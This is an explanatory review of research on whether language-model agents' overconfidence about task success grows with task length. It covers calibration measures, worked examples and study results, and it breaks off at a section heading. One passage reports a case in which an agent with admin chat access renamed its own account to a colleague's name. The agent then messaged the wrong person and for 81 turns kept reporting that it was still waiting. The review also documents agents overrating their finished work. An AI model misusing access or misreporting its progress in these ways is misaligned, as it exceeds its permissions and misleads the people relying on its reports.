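# Does language-model agents' overconfidence grow with task length?

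## Predicted success, verified success and what counts as a longer task

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine, file editor or command line, reads the result and chooses its next action. A step is one action and the environment's response to it. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last, and is also called a trajectory, rollout or episode in papers.

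People who delegate work to an agent want to know how likely it is to succeed, since it may run for many minutes before anyone looks at the result. The simplest method is to ask a model for a probability and compare its answers with the outcomes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with coding tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* and found every model they tested overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the same with newer models in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished work and gave it an average 77% chance of being correct, but 22% of it was correct.

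Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same runs about whether this excess grows as tasks get longer, because there are several ways to measure both overconfidence and task length.

Verified success means success according to a test, a known answer or the final state of the environment, not the agent's own report. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files, and counted a repair as successful if it passed the tests. The check is often less strict for open-ended research questions. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the agent's final answer with the known one. Both checks count each run as either a success or a failure, so an agent that finishes nine tenths of the work has failed.

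### Before, during and after a run

Researchers ask a model for its confidence before, during or after a run. Before the run, the model has only the task and perhaps the materials. During the run it also has the work so far, and afterwards it has the finished product. Kaddour and colleagues asked at all three points. Their "before" agent could read the code repository but could not run or change anything. Their "during" agent gave estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps, and their "after" agent received the proposed repair. In one case where the repair failed, the estimates were 72% before the run, 78% partway through and 92% at the end.

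The agent that estimates the chance of success need not be the one doing the task. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent built on the same model, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself after every tool call and again after it had submitted its answer. When asked for an estimate before starting, a model that reasons at length could solve a small task in full and then "predict" that it will succeed, so Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero for their single-step tasks.

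In all these cases the probability concerns the final result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) distinguishes this from confidence that the current step is correct. A long task usually has many valid routes, so there may be no fact about whether a given step was the right one, but the final outcome can be checked.

### Four measures

Write cᵢ for the confidence stated for run i, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Write Yᵢ for its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and N for the number of runs. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus the success rate:

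gap = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ Yᵢ

The second term is also called the base rate of that set of tasks. The gap is measured in percentage points, and a negative value means underconfidence. Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. both use this definition, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts it from psychology.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap. An agent that is 40 points too high on half its runs and 40 points too low on the other half has a gap of zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. It sorts the runs into bins by stated confidence, takes the distance between confidence and success in each bin, and averages those distances with a weight for the number of runs nₘ in bin m:

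ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |success rate in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

An agent is calibrated if its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Such an agent has an ECE of zero apart from sampling noise. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether an agent was overconfident or underconfident. It is never smaller than the size of the gap, and it is larger only when some bins err in the opposite direction from others. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Hathidara uses ten, and *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses twenty. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) shows that changing the number can change ECE sharply when a model's stated confidences cluster on a few values.

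The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The second term is zero only when c equals p, so an agent minimises its expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. The first term depends on the tasks and not on the forecaster, which complicates comparisons across task lengths. A forecaster who always gives the exact base rate scores 0.16 on tasks with 80% success and 0.21 on tasks with 30% success. A worse Brier score on longer tasks therefore doesn't prove worse calibration.

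The remaining measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Discrimination is the researchers' term for this ability to rank successes above failures, and an agent can have excellent discrimination even when its confidence is far too high.

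In a hypothetical set of ten runs, three succeed. Agent A states 95%, 90% and 85% for the successes and 80%, 80%, 75%, 75%, 70%, 70% and 60% for the failures. Agent B states 30% for every run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 78% | 30% |
| Success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Overconfidence gap | 48 points | 0 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |

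Agent A gives every success a higher confidence than any failure, so its three most confident results are all successes. However, its probabilities add up to about eight expected successes, and only three runs succeed. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help in choosing between runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point about any constant forecast set at the base rate.

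Real data show milder versions of Agent A. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the "before" and "after" estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex, the model had its best AUROC in their summary of methods, 0.68, but also its largest gap, 44 points. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), which studies groups of models that deliberate together, also finds that confidence ranks candidate answers better than it estimates their chance of being right. The numeric scale is easier to correct than the ranking, since any correction that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged. A fall in AUROC on long tasks is therefore not by itself evidence of growing overconfidence.

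AUROC can also mislead when researchers pool many steps from many runs. Hathidara lists three reasons why a step from a successful run may carry higher confidence: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end. Only the second would show that the model can foresee the attempt's outcome. To isolate it, he compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step number. This control matters because, in three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86.

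### When the gap grows although confidence falls

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of short tasks and predicts an 85% chance of success on average. On long tasks, it succeeds 30% of the time and predicts 75%. Its confidence is 10 points lower on long tasks, but its success rate is 50 points lower, so its overconfidence grows from 5 points to 45 even though it is less confident.

Overconfidence can also be measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. On the short tasks, the agent's stated odds are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and the true odds are 4, so it overstated its odds by a factor of 1.4, a log-odds difference of about 0.35. On the long tasks, the stated odds are 3 and the true odds are about 0.43, so it overstated them by a factor of 7, a log-odds difference of about 1.95.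 The agent's overconfidence is greater on the long tasks on both scales.

Measuring overconfidence in percentage points and in log-odds can give different results, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time can be at most 5 points overconfident, while one that succeeds 50% of the time can be overconfident by up to 50. An agent that always triples its true odds states about 98% when its success rate is 95%, 75% when it is 50%, and about 14% when it is 5%. Its error in log-odds is the same each time, but the gap in points rises from 3 to 25 and then falls to 9. The two measures can even show opposite trends as tasks get longer. If an agent states 99% and achieves 95% on short tasks, but states 60% and achieves 40% on long ones, the gap grows from 4 points to 20 while the difference in log-odds halves, from about 1.65 to 0.81.

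Success usually falls from a high level as tasks lengthen, which leaves more room for predicted success to exceed it. Some of the growth in the gap, measured in percentage points, may come only from this extra room. Research on human judgment often uses log-odds for related reasons. For instance, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits a model that is linear in log-odds to relate people's stated probabilities that a cell is a blast (an immature blood cell) to the true probabilities.

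But log-odds also have a defect near 0% and 100%. A forecast of 100% has infinite log-odds, so a researcher must cap it somewhere, and the choice of cap can strongly affect the result. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 units, more than the whole error on the long tasks above, though few users would notice the difference. Real agents do make forecasts in this range. Gemini's estimates before the run averaged 99% in the data of Kaddour and colleagues. The gap in points is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work, since it converts directly into unexpected failures. Log-odds are a sensible second measure for testing whether the agent's judgment itself deteriorates with length.

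### What makes a task long

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. It then reported for 81 more turns that it was still waiting. The run lasted 22 minutes and took 98 agent actions. Its only effects outside the agent were a renamed account and a message in the wrong person's inbox.

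This run was long when measured in turns or minutes, but the task required little work. Required length is how much work a good solution needs, regardless of what any agent does, while realized length is how much a particular run took, including repeated failures. In an example from Wang, Wen and colleagues, failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

Sorting runs by realized length therefore puts part of the outcome into the measure of length, and the effect can be large. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that, with a DeepSeek model on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, 88.7% of runs that ended within 20 actions succeeded, against 6.9% of those that took 61 to 100. An agent that predicted an 80% chance of success before every run would look 9 points underconfident on the short runs and 73 points overconfident on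 the long ones, even though its forecast was always the same and the long runs may not have come from tasks that needed more steps.

Required length avoids this circularity but is harder to establish. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy needs. Finding and buying wireless headphones under $200, for example, has a required length of eight, however many clicks an agent wastes. The paper separately counts nested subgoals and branches, so a purely sequential job scores 1 even if it is long, while "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" scores 3. With these definitions, the researchers can lengthen a task deliberately and observe the effect.

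In practice, most researchers settle for measuring a task's length by a reference solution. This is sometimes a computed shortest path, as for the puzzle game Sokoban in *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), and sometimes an expert's action sequence, which need not be the shortest. The resulting length labels are not comparable between studies. *Travel Back To Move Forward* classes a task in the simulated household ALFWorld as long at eight or more actions, while the English-language web searches of Li and colleagues averaged more than thirty steps.

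A step count also doesn't measure time, because one tool call may take a second or an hour. *AgentTime* (2026) examines whether agents can estimate their own running time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assigns a human time to each task. Software engineers attempt the task against the clock, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. METR does not use the time the AI takes. Human time therefore measures required length, though it surely reflects some difficulty too, since people are slower on problems they find hard.

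The measures can diverge within one set of tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer's screen, finds that agents take more steps on tasks that take people longer, but that their success correlates only partly with human time. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 44.4% were hard for the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues add tokens, participating agents, working sessions and external changes to these measures, and conclude that no single step count defines a long task.

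### Two questions in one

"Does overconfidence grow with task length?" can mean two things. The across-task question is whether the gap is larger on longer tasks than on shorter ones, when different tasks are compared at the same point, such as before the run. The within-run question is whether the gap grows from the start to the end of a single run, which requires comparing different moments on the same tasks.

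Across tasks, stated confidence and success both change, and the gap between them grows whenever confidence falls by less than success does. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for multimodal assistants, success fell by about 43 percentage points from the shortest to the longest tasks within a family, so confidence would have to fall by the same amount to keep the gap constant. Within a fixed set of runs, the success rate cannot change because each run has one outcome, so the gap grows only if stated confidence rises.

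An answer to one question therefore doesn't settle the other. Suppose the agent from the earlier example starts its long tasks at 75% confidence, ends them at 55% and succeeds on 30%, while it starts its short tasks at 85%, ends them at 80% and succeeds on 80%. The gap between confidence and success is larger on long tasks at both the start (45 points against 5) and the end (25 against 0), but it shrinks during both kinds of run. If an agent's initial forecasts tracked difficulty well and its confidence then rose gradually by the same amount on all tasks, the gap could grow during each run without being larger on long tasks.

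Some data sets mix the two questions by accident. Suppose 100 runs contain 40 successes, and 50 of the runs, including 35 of the successes, end by step 20. If the agent states a 70% chance of success at every step of every run, its forecast is 30 points too high at step 1. At step 21, only 50 runs remain, of which 5 will succeed, so the same forecast is 60 points too high. Lin and colleagues warn that the runs that reach a late checkpoint are a shrinking and changing subset of those that began. They ask for calibration to be measured separately at each checkpoint, so that opposite errors early and late in a run don't cancel out.

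Measuring progress as a fraction of the run keeps the set of runs the same at every point. Kaddour and colleagues do this with their three checkpoints, and Li and colleagues do it with eleven equally spaced points, for runs of at least eleven steps. However, while an agent is still working, nobody knows what fraction of the run it has completed.

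## The view that overconfidence grows with task length

The case for this view is that verified success falls as tasks lengthen, while stated confidence falls more slowly or not at all. If both premises are true, the gap between confidence and success must widen. This argument concerns the across-task question. It has to combine findings from separate studies because the studies below that measured how length affects success did not record confidence, and most of the work on confidence and difficulty used single questions instead of agent tasks.

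### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 98% of the time and one failed step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% at 10 steps, 36% at 50 and 13% at 100. An agent that states 75% confidence on every task is then 7 points too low at 10 steps, 39 points too high at 50 and 62 points too high at 100. The gap also widens when measured in odds, with the agent overstating its odds of success about fivefold at 50 steps and twentyfold at 100.

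In this example the steps never get harder and the agent never changes its forecast. An error rate that has little effect on a short task is enough to make most long tasks fail.

The formula assumes that every step has the same success rate, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent can't recover from a mistake. Real agents often recover, for instance by running a test, reading the error message and editing the file again. The table shows how success changes when these assumptions are relaxed, with the error of a constant 75% forecast in brackets.

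| Assumption | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no recovery | 82% (−7) | 36% (+39) | 13% (+62) |
| Agent repairs half its errors | 90% (−15) | 61% (+14) | 37% (+38) |
| Agent repairs nine errors in ten | 98% (−23) | 90% (−15) | 82% (−7) |
| Half of runs flawless, 96% per step in the rest | 83% (−8) | 56% (+19) | 51% (+24) |

An agent that repairs nine errors in ten succeeds as often on 100-step tasks as an agent without recovery does on 10-step tasks, and a constant forecast of 75% is too low for it at every length shown. Success also declines more slowly when errors cluster in the same runs. In the last row, the average step still succeeds 98% of the time, but the failures are concentrated in runs that were likely to fail anyway. Success falls faster than 0.98ⁿ only if the steps of longer tasks are less reliable, perhaps because the agent loses track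 of earlier results.

The same arithmetic applies when confidence falls too slowly. An agent that repairs none of its errors but forecasts as if it repaired half would state 90%, 61% and 37% at the three lengths, when the true rates are 82%, 36% and 13%. Its forecasts are too high by 9, 24 and 23 points. The gap peaks at about 25 points near 69 steps and shrinks to 12 points at 200 steps, as both rates approach zero. The agent's stated odds of success, however, keep growing relative to the true odds, from about twice as high at 10 steps to about nine times as high at 200. The view therefore predicts a widening gap in percentage points only over lengths where the success rate can still fall substantially.

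### Does success fall with length?

The best-controlled evidence comes from *InteractiveWorld*, which measured each task's length by a reference solution and compared the task with others of the same kind. In its 120 tasks, a model sees through a simulated person's smart glasses and tells that person what to do, for example how to put away bottles of chemicals in a laboratory. A second model plays the person and carries out the instructions, and the simulator checks where the objects end up. The second model completed every task with correct guidance and none without guidance, so the failures can mostly be attributed to the model giving the instructions.

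The tasks belong to six families of 20. For each task, the researchers took the best available count of the actions needed, then rescaled it so that the shortest task in each family scored 0 and the longest scored 1. They averaged the results of eight models on each task and fitted a line with a separate baseline for each family (family fixed effects). This prevents a family whose tasks are both long and hard from creating a trend by itself. Success fell by 43.1 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 58.1. Of the 48 curves, one for each model in each family, 45 sloped downwards.

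The researchers call this result provisional, partly because they had to reconstruct some of the lengths from saved records. Not every family showed a statistically significant decline on its own. Because of the rescaling, the slope can't be converted into a loss per action. Longer tasks within a family may also require more searching or have stricter safety rules, and fixed effects don't control for those differences.

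In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured length differently, by the number of turns that must happen one after another. Their 580 scenarios cover office work such as email, calendars and customer service. Tool calls that can run at the same time count as one turn, and a new turn begins when a call needs an earlier result. For example, looking up a customer's profile and today's date takes one turn, and listing that customer's orders from the past 30 days takes a second. Claude Opus 4.5's average score across three software frameworks fell steadily from 82.3 at one turn to 51.2 at seven. The score fell less as the number of available tools grew, from 78.2 with one tool to 62.3 with seven.

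This curve covers only one model, and its values for the longest scenarios probably come from few examples, since most scenarios need one to three turns and the mean is 2.09. The scoring may also exaggerate the decline, because a judge model compared the agent's tool calls with a single reference sequence, and a longer sequence gives the agent more chances to differ from it harmlessly. Naik and colleagues tried to limit this by removing scenarios with several equally good routes, and their judge agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 cases.

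Even taken at face value, the decline is much smaller than it would be if each turn failed independently. If each of seven turns were as risky as a whole one-turn scenario, the score would be about 0.823⁷, or 26%, half of what the agent achieved.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran the largest of the three studies, *Beyond pass@1*. They had ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) attempt each of 396 tasks three times. They sorted the tasks by estimated human working time into four groups of 99, each split equally among software, web research and document tasks. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded completely, then a partial-credit score for each kind of work, which is the weighted share of subtasks completed.

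| Estimated human time | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Complete success fell by 24 points overall but stopped falling after the third group. Software scores halved, while document scores barely moved. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same human length needs 15 to 25. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, the three strongest models on the longest tasks, lost 11 to 14 points between the shortest and longest groups, while Qwen3 30B lost 42. Limits on the steps and tokens in each run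 may have held down scores on the longest tasks, and the human times are mostly estimates.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than independent steps would predict, because errors are correlated. Their figures only partly support this. They treat a task in the third group as four short ones, so Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer ones, but it succeeded on 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than predicted in that group. In the second group, where a task counts as two short ones, six of the ten did worse. Correlated errors are also a doubtful explanation, because at a fixed error rate per step, clustered errors make a flawless run more likely, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

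The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, which suggests that accumulated errors aren't the only cause of failure. Small mistakes can't have built up much in runs that failed this early, unless the first subtask is itself long.

The evidence therefore supports the first premise well as a general tendency, although the decline is usually gentler than the independent-steps formula implies and is hardly present in some kinds of work. Average confidence would have to fall by 24 to 43 points over the range of task lengths in these studies to keep the gap constant.

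### Does confidence keep up with difficulty?

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, now called the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, which leaves it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

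*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a preregistered test of this effect in eleven models. Across six sets of questions, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where accuracy was high.

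Those question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from United States life tables. On average, the models stated a probability of 34.2% for a one-year margin, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, when it was 92.0%. The true probability fell by 82 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest, while stated confidence fell by only 46. The overconfidence also grows when measured in log-odds, so the percentage scale doesn't explain it.

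This supports the second premise in its milder form, where confidence falls but not far enough. However, the models differed widely. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence rose as the best achievable score fell. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence stayed the same however hard the question was, and a slope of 0 means that confidence fell as much as the best achievable score did. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.732, and one of them, Claude Haiku 3, hardly adjusted its confidence, with a slope of 0.996. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.168, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of only 0.053. The two groups overlap a little: Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, had a lower slope than the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. Still, the second premise is only weakly true for most of the reasoning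 models on this test.

Earlier models did worse in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. When Llama-3-70B gave an answer and its confidence together, its accuracy fell from 90% in high-school biology to 31% in expert chemistry. Its expected calibration error rose from 2 to 51 points because its confidence fell much less than its accuracy.

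Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence is less sensitive to difficulty than people's, and suggest that a model defaults to a standard level of confidence whatever the question. The comparison with people is loose, because the human data come from a 2008 study by Don Moore and Paul Healy whose original questions were not available to give the models. The finding that the models' own confidence varies little with difficulty doesn't depend on that comparison. GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely when the researchers had it estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them, though still less closely than people's did.

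Models can also have trouble recognising difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the hardest tasks, but that their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success. The models rated the tasks' difficulty, not their own probability of success, but a model that can't distinguish a moderately hard task from an easy one has little basis for lowering its forecast on the harder one.

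### From single questions to agents

The statistical explanation for the hard-easy effect should also apply to agents, since it applies to any forecaster whose confidence is a noisy guide to success. If length lowers an agent's chance of success, and the agent's confidence only partly reflects this, its overconfidence will grow with task length. The same would happen if difficulty, rather than length, lowered the chance of success and longer tasks tended to be harder.

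The size of the effect is much harder to generalize to agents. Each LifeEval question gives the margin allowed, and a margin of one year is plainly harder to hit than a margin of twenty. An agent fixing a bug usually can't tell beforehand whether the repair will take 10 steps or 100, so its forecast before the run may vary with length even less than a reasoning model's confidence varied with the margin. During a run, however, the agent receives test results and error messages, which a model answering a single question doesn't get. These could lower its confidence on tasks that turn out to be long.

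Good calibration on questions doesn't guarantee good calibration in agents, so we can't assume that agents share the low slopes of reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slope of only 0.092 on LifeEval, but agents built on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, greatly overrated finished software repairs in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. These results come from different models doing different work, so they don't measure a change in calibration.

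Other agent studies also find that confidence is far too high on long tasks. Halfway through the long web searches that Li and colleagues studied, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with expected calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.66. Neither result compares short tasks with long ones of the same kind, so neither shows whether overconfidence grows with length. Comparing one study's short tasks with another's long tasks wouldn't show this, because the models, the tasks and the wording of the question would also differ. Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step wouldn't show it either, because the product tends to shrink as steps are added, whatever the agent thinks of its overall chances.

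A search found no study that reports both agents' stated confidence and their verified success on short, medium and long tasks. For agents, the second premise therefore remains an inference from work on single questions.

If agents' confidence responded to task length as the chat models' confidence responded to difficulty in LifeEval, the 43-point fall in success in *InteractiveWorld* would widen the gap between confidence and success by about 32 points, on a rough calculation. If it responded as the reasoning models' confidence did, the gap would widen by about 7 points. A study of ordinary size would easily detect a 32-point change but could miss a 7-point one. With 100 tasks split into a shorter and a longer half, and success near 30%, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 9 points from chance alone.

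## The view that agents correct their forecasts as they work

An agent that has taken fifty steps has far more evidence about its task than it had at the start. It has read the relevant files or web pages, tried some commands and seen the error messages. If it uses this evidence well, its forecasts should improve during the run. Overconfidence at the start of a long task would then matter less, because the agent could warn its user once the work went wrong.

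Barkan and colleagues hypothesized that agents would correct their forecasts as they worked, but most of their results from following agents through software repairs contradicted this. Two other studies found that agents' confidence fell on average during runs, but the drop poorly predicted which runs would fail.

### What self-correction requires

Suppose 30 of 100 runs will succeed, and a forecaster who knows only this base rate gives each a 30% chance of success. Halfway through, the agent's code passes a check in 40 runs, of which 24 will succeed, and fails it in the other 60, of which 6 will succeed. The best forecasts are now 60% after a pass and 10% after a fail. The average forecast across all 100 runs is still 30%, but the Brier score has improved from 0.21 to 0.15 and AUROC has risen from 0.5 to 0.79.

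New evidence therefore changes a good forecaster's individual estimates but not their average. An overconfident agent also needs to lower its average. Suppose an agent states 75% confidence at the start of all 100 runs and 45% halfway through all of them, and 30 of the runs pass the check. The gap between its confidence and its success rate has shrunk from 45 points to 15, but its AUROC is still 0.5 because it gave the same estimates to runs that passed and runs that failed. Self-correction would lower confidence on average and lower it most in the runs that are going to fail.

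Research on reasoning models gives some reason to expect agents to correct their forecasts as they work. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' confidence as they reasoned through questions on general knowledge, mathematics and other subjects. In one example, a model answered "Cleisthenes" wherever the researchers cut its reasoning short, but its confidence changed along the way. It rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Calibration improved steadily during reasoning in reasoning models, but not in ordinary chat models.

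*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports the opposite for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model predicted how confident experts were in scientific claims. On claims from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, its estimates were 6 points too high without reasoning and 21 points too high with 384 tokens to reason. This test compares a model's confidence with that of experts, not with the accuracy of its own answers, so it doesn't directly contradict Yoon and colleagues. Neither study involved agents, which also see how their environment responds.

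### Asking the working agent after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, dropping one for technical reasons. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without extended reasoning as two. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, which was almost always enough. Whenever they asked an agent for a forecast, they told it how many calls it had used so far.

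The instructions encouraged caution by telling the agent that the task might be impossible for it and that the researchers were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the repair. All ten models were overconfident anyway. On average, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

Runs ended at different times, so Barkan and colleagues carried each finished run's last estimate forward to the later steps. If an agent submitted its repair after 15 calls, its estimate from call 15 also counted at calls 16 to 70. Every step therefore included the same runs, so the rise in the Sonnet models' confidence can't have come from easy runs dropping out.

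The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues explain that confidence climbed quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail. In an invented example, average confidence starts at 72% in the successful runs and 66% in the failing ones. After ten calls it is 90% and 75%, so the two groups are easier to tell apart. After forty calls it is 95% and 92%, because the failing runs have nearly caught up. Average confidence has risen throughout, but the groups are now harder to tell apart than at the start.

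An agent may become as confident in failing runs as in successful ones because it can't see the tests that will decide the outcome. It can write its own check, but that check may pass only because it rests on the same misunderstanding as the repair. Barkan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The OpenAI models did better at ranking, and their AUROC increased as they worked, except for GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning. The increase from the first tool call to after submission was significant for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning. Several Sonnet models also recovered some of their ability to rank once they reflected on the submitted work. The models that reasoned at length were no less overconfident than the others and had no higher AUROC, so the advantage that Yoon and colleagues found on questions did not extend to these agents.

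Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues suggests that some of these models can lower their forecasts when they receive clear evidence of failure. They offered each model nine small programming jobs in a row, with $1 gained for each success and $1 lost for each failure. The model could decline a job, and it learned the result of each job it accepted. They chose the jobs so that the chance of success was 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident over the series, although no model's average forecast came down to 50%. During a software repair, nobody tells the agent whether its work has succeeded. It has to infer from ambiguous signs that the work is going badly, and the Sonnet models did this poorly.

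### A separate agent watching the work

Confidence moved the other way during the runs that Kaddour and colleagues studied. Each SWE-bench Pro repair could take up to about 15 minutes. The assessor was a separate agent built on the same model. At each of the three checkpoints, it read the work so far, considered whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, and estimated the chance of success. The table also includes the estimates from before and after the run, and gives gaps in percentage points.

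| Model and success rate | Measure | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Gap | +35 | +32 | +28 | +12 | +39 |
| | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Gap | +77 | +65 | +58 | +45 | +55 |
| | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Gap | +37 | +31 | +10 | −10 | +34 |
| | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

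The change in the gap, taken alone, suggests that the agents corrected themselves as they worked. Between the 25% and 75% checkpoints, the gap fell by 20 points for GPT and Gemini and by 41 for Claude. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's.

However, confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and report that average confidence in the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). For GPT and Gemini, the size of the drop was not significantly related to the outcome. Gemini's AUROC did rise from 0.49 to 0.64, but only 22 of its runs succeeded. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 0.64 is about 0.14 either way, so the rise may be due to chance.

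If forecasts fall far enough in every run, their average will eventually drop below the true success rate, whatever the forecaster knows. Claude's average forecast was 10 points too high at the 50% checkpoint and 10 points too low at the 75% checkpoint. But its expected calibration error was about 20 points, larger than either gap, so some of its estimates were too high while others were too low.

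The assessor may have mistaken unfinished work for failing work. Three quarters of the way through a run, even a sound repair may lack its last edits and final check. An assessor that treats this as a bad sign will lower its estimate of success in every run, which is the pattern Kaddour and colleagues found. They did not test this explanation either.

Most of the lost confidence returned when an assessor reviewed the finished repair. The gap was then 39 points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. For GPT and Claude, this is almost the same as before the run, when the assessor had seen no attempt at a solution. For all three models, the estimates after the run ranked the outcomes slightly less accurately than those before it, though the differences are too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks.

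These changes come from comparing different forecasters, so they don't show that any one of them revised its forecast. The reviewer received the task and the finished repair but not the record of how the working agent produced it, so it may never have seen the confusion that made the assessor less confident during the run. In one task, the working agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine. The reviewer saw a plausible-looking repair and gave it 82%, but the repair failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished repair leads the reviewer to focus on whether it looks right rather than on what made the task hard. An instruction to look for bugs reduced the gap but did not close it.

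### Long searches and changes of direction

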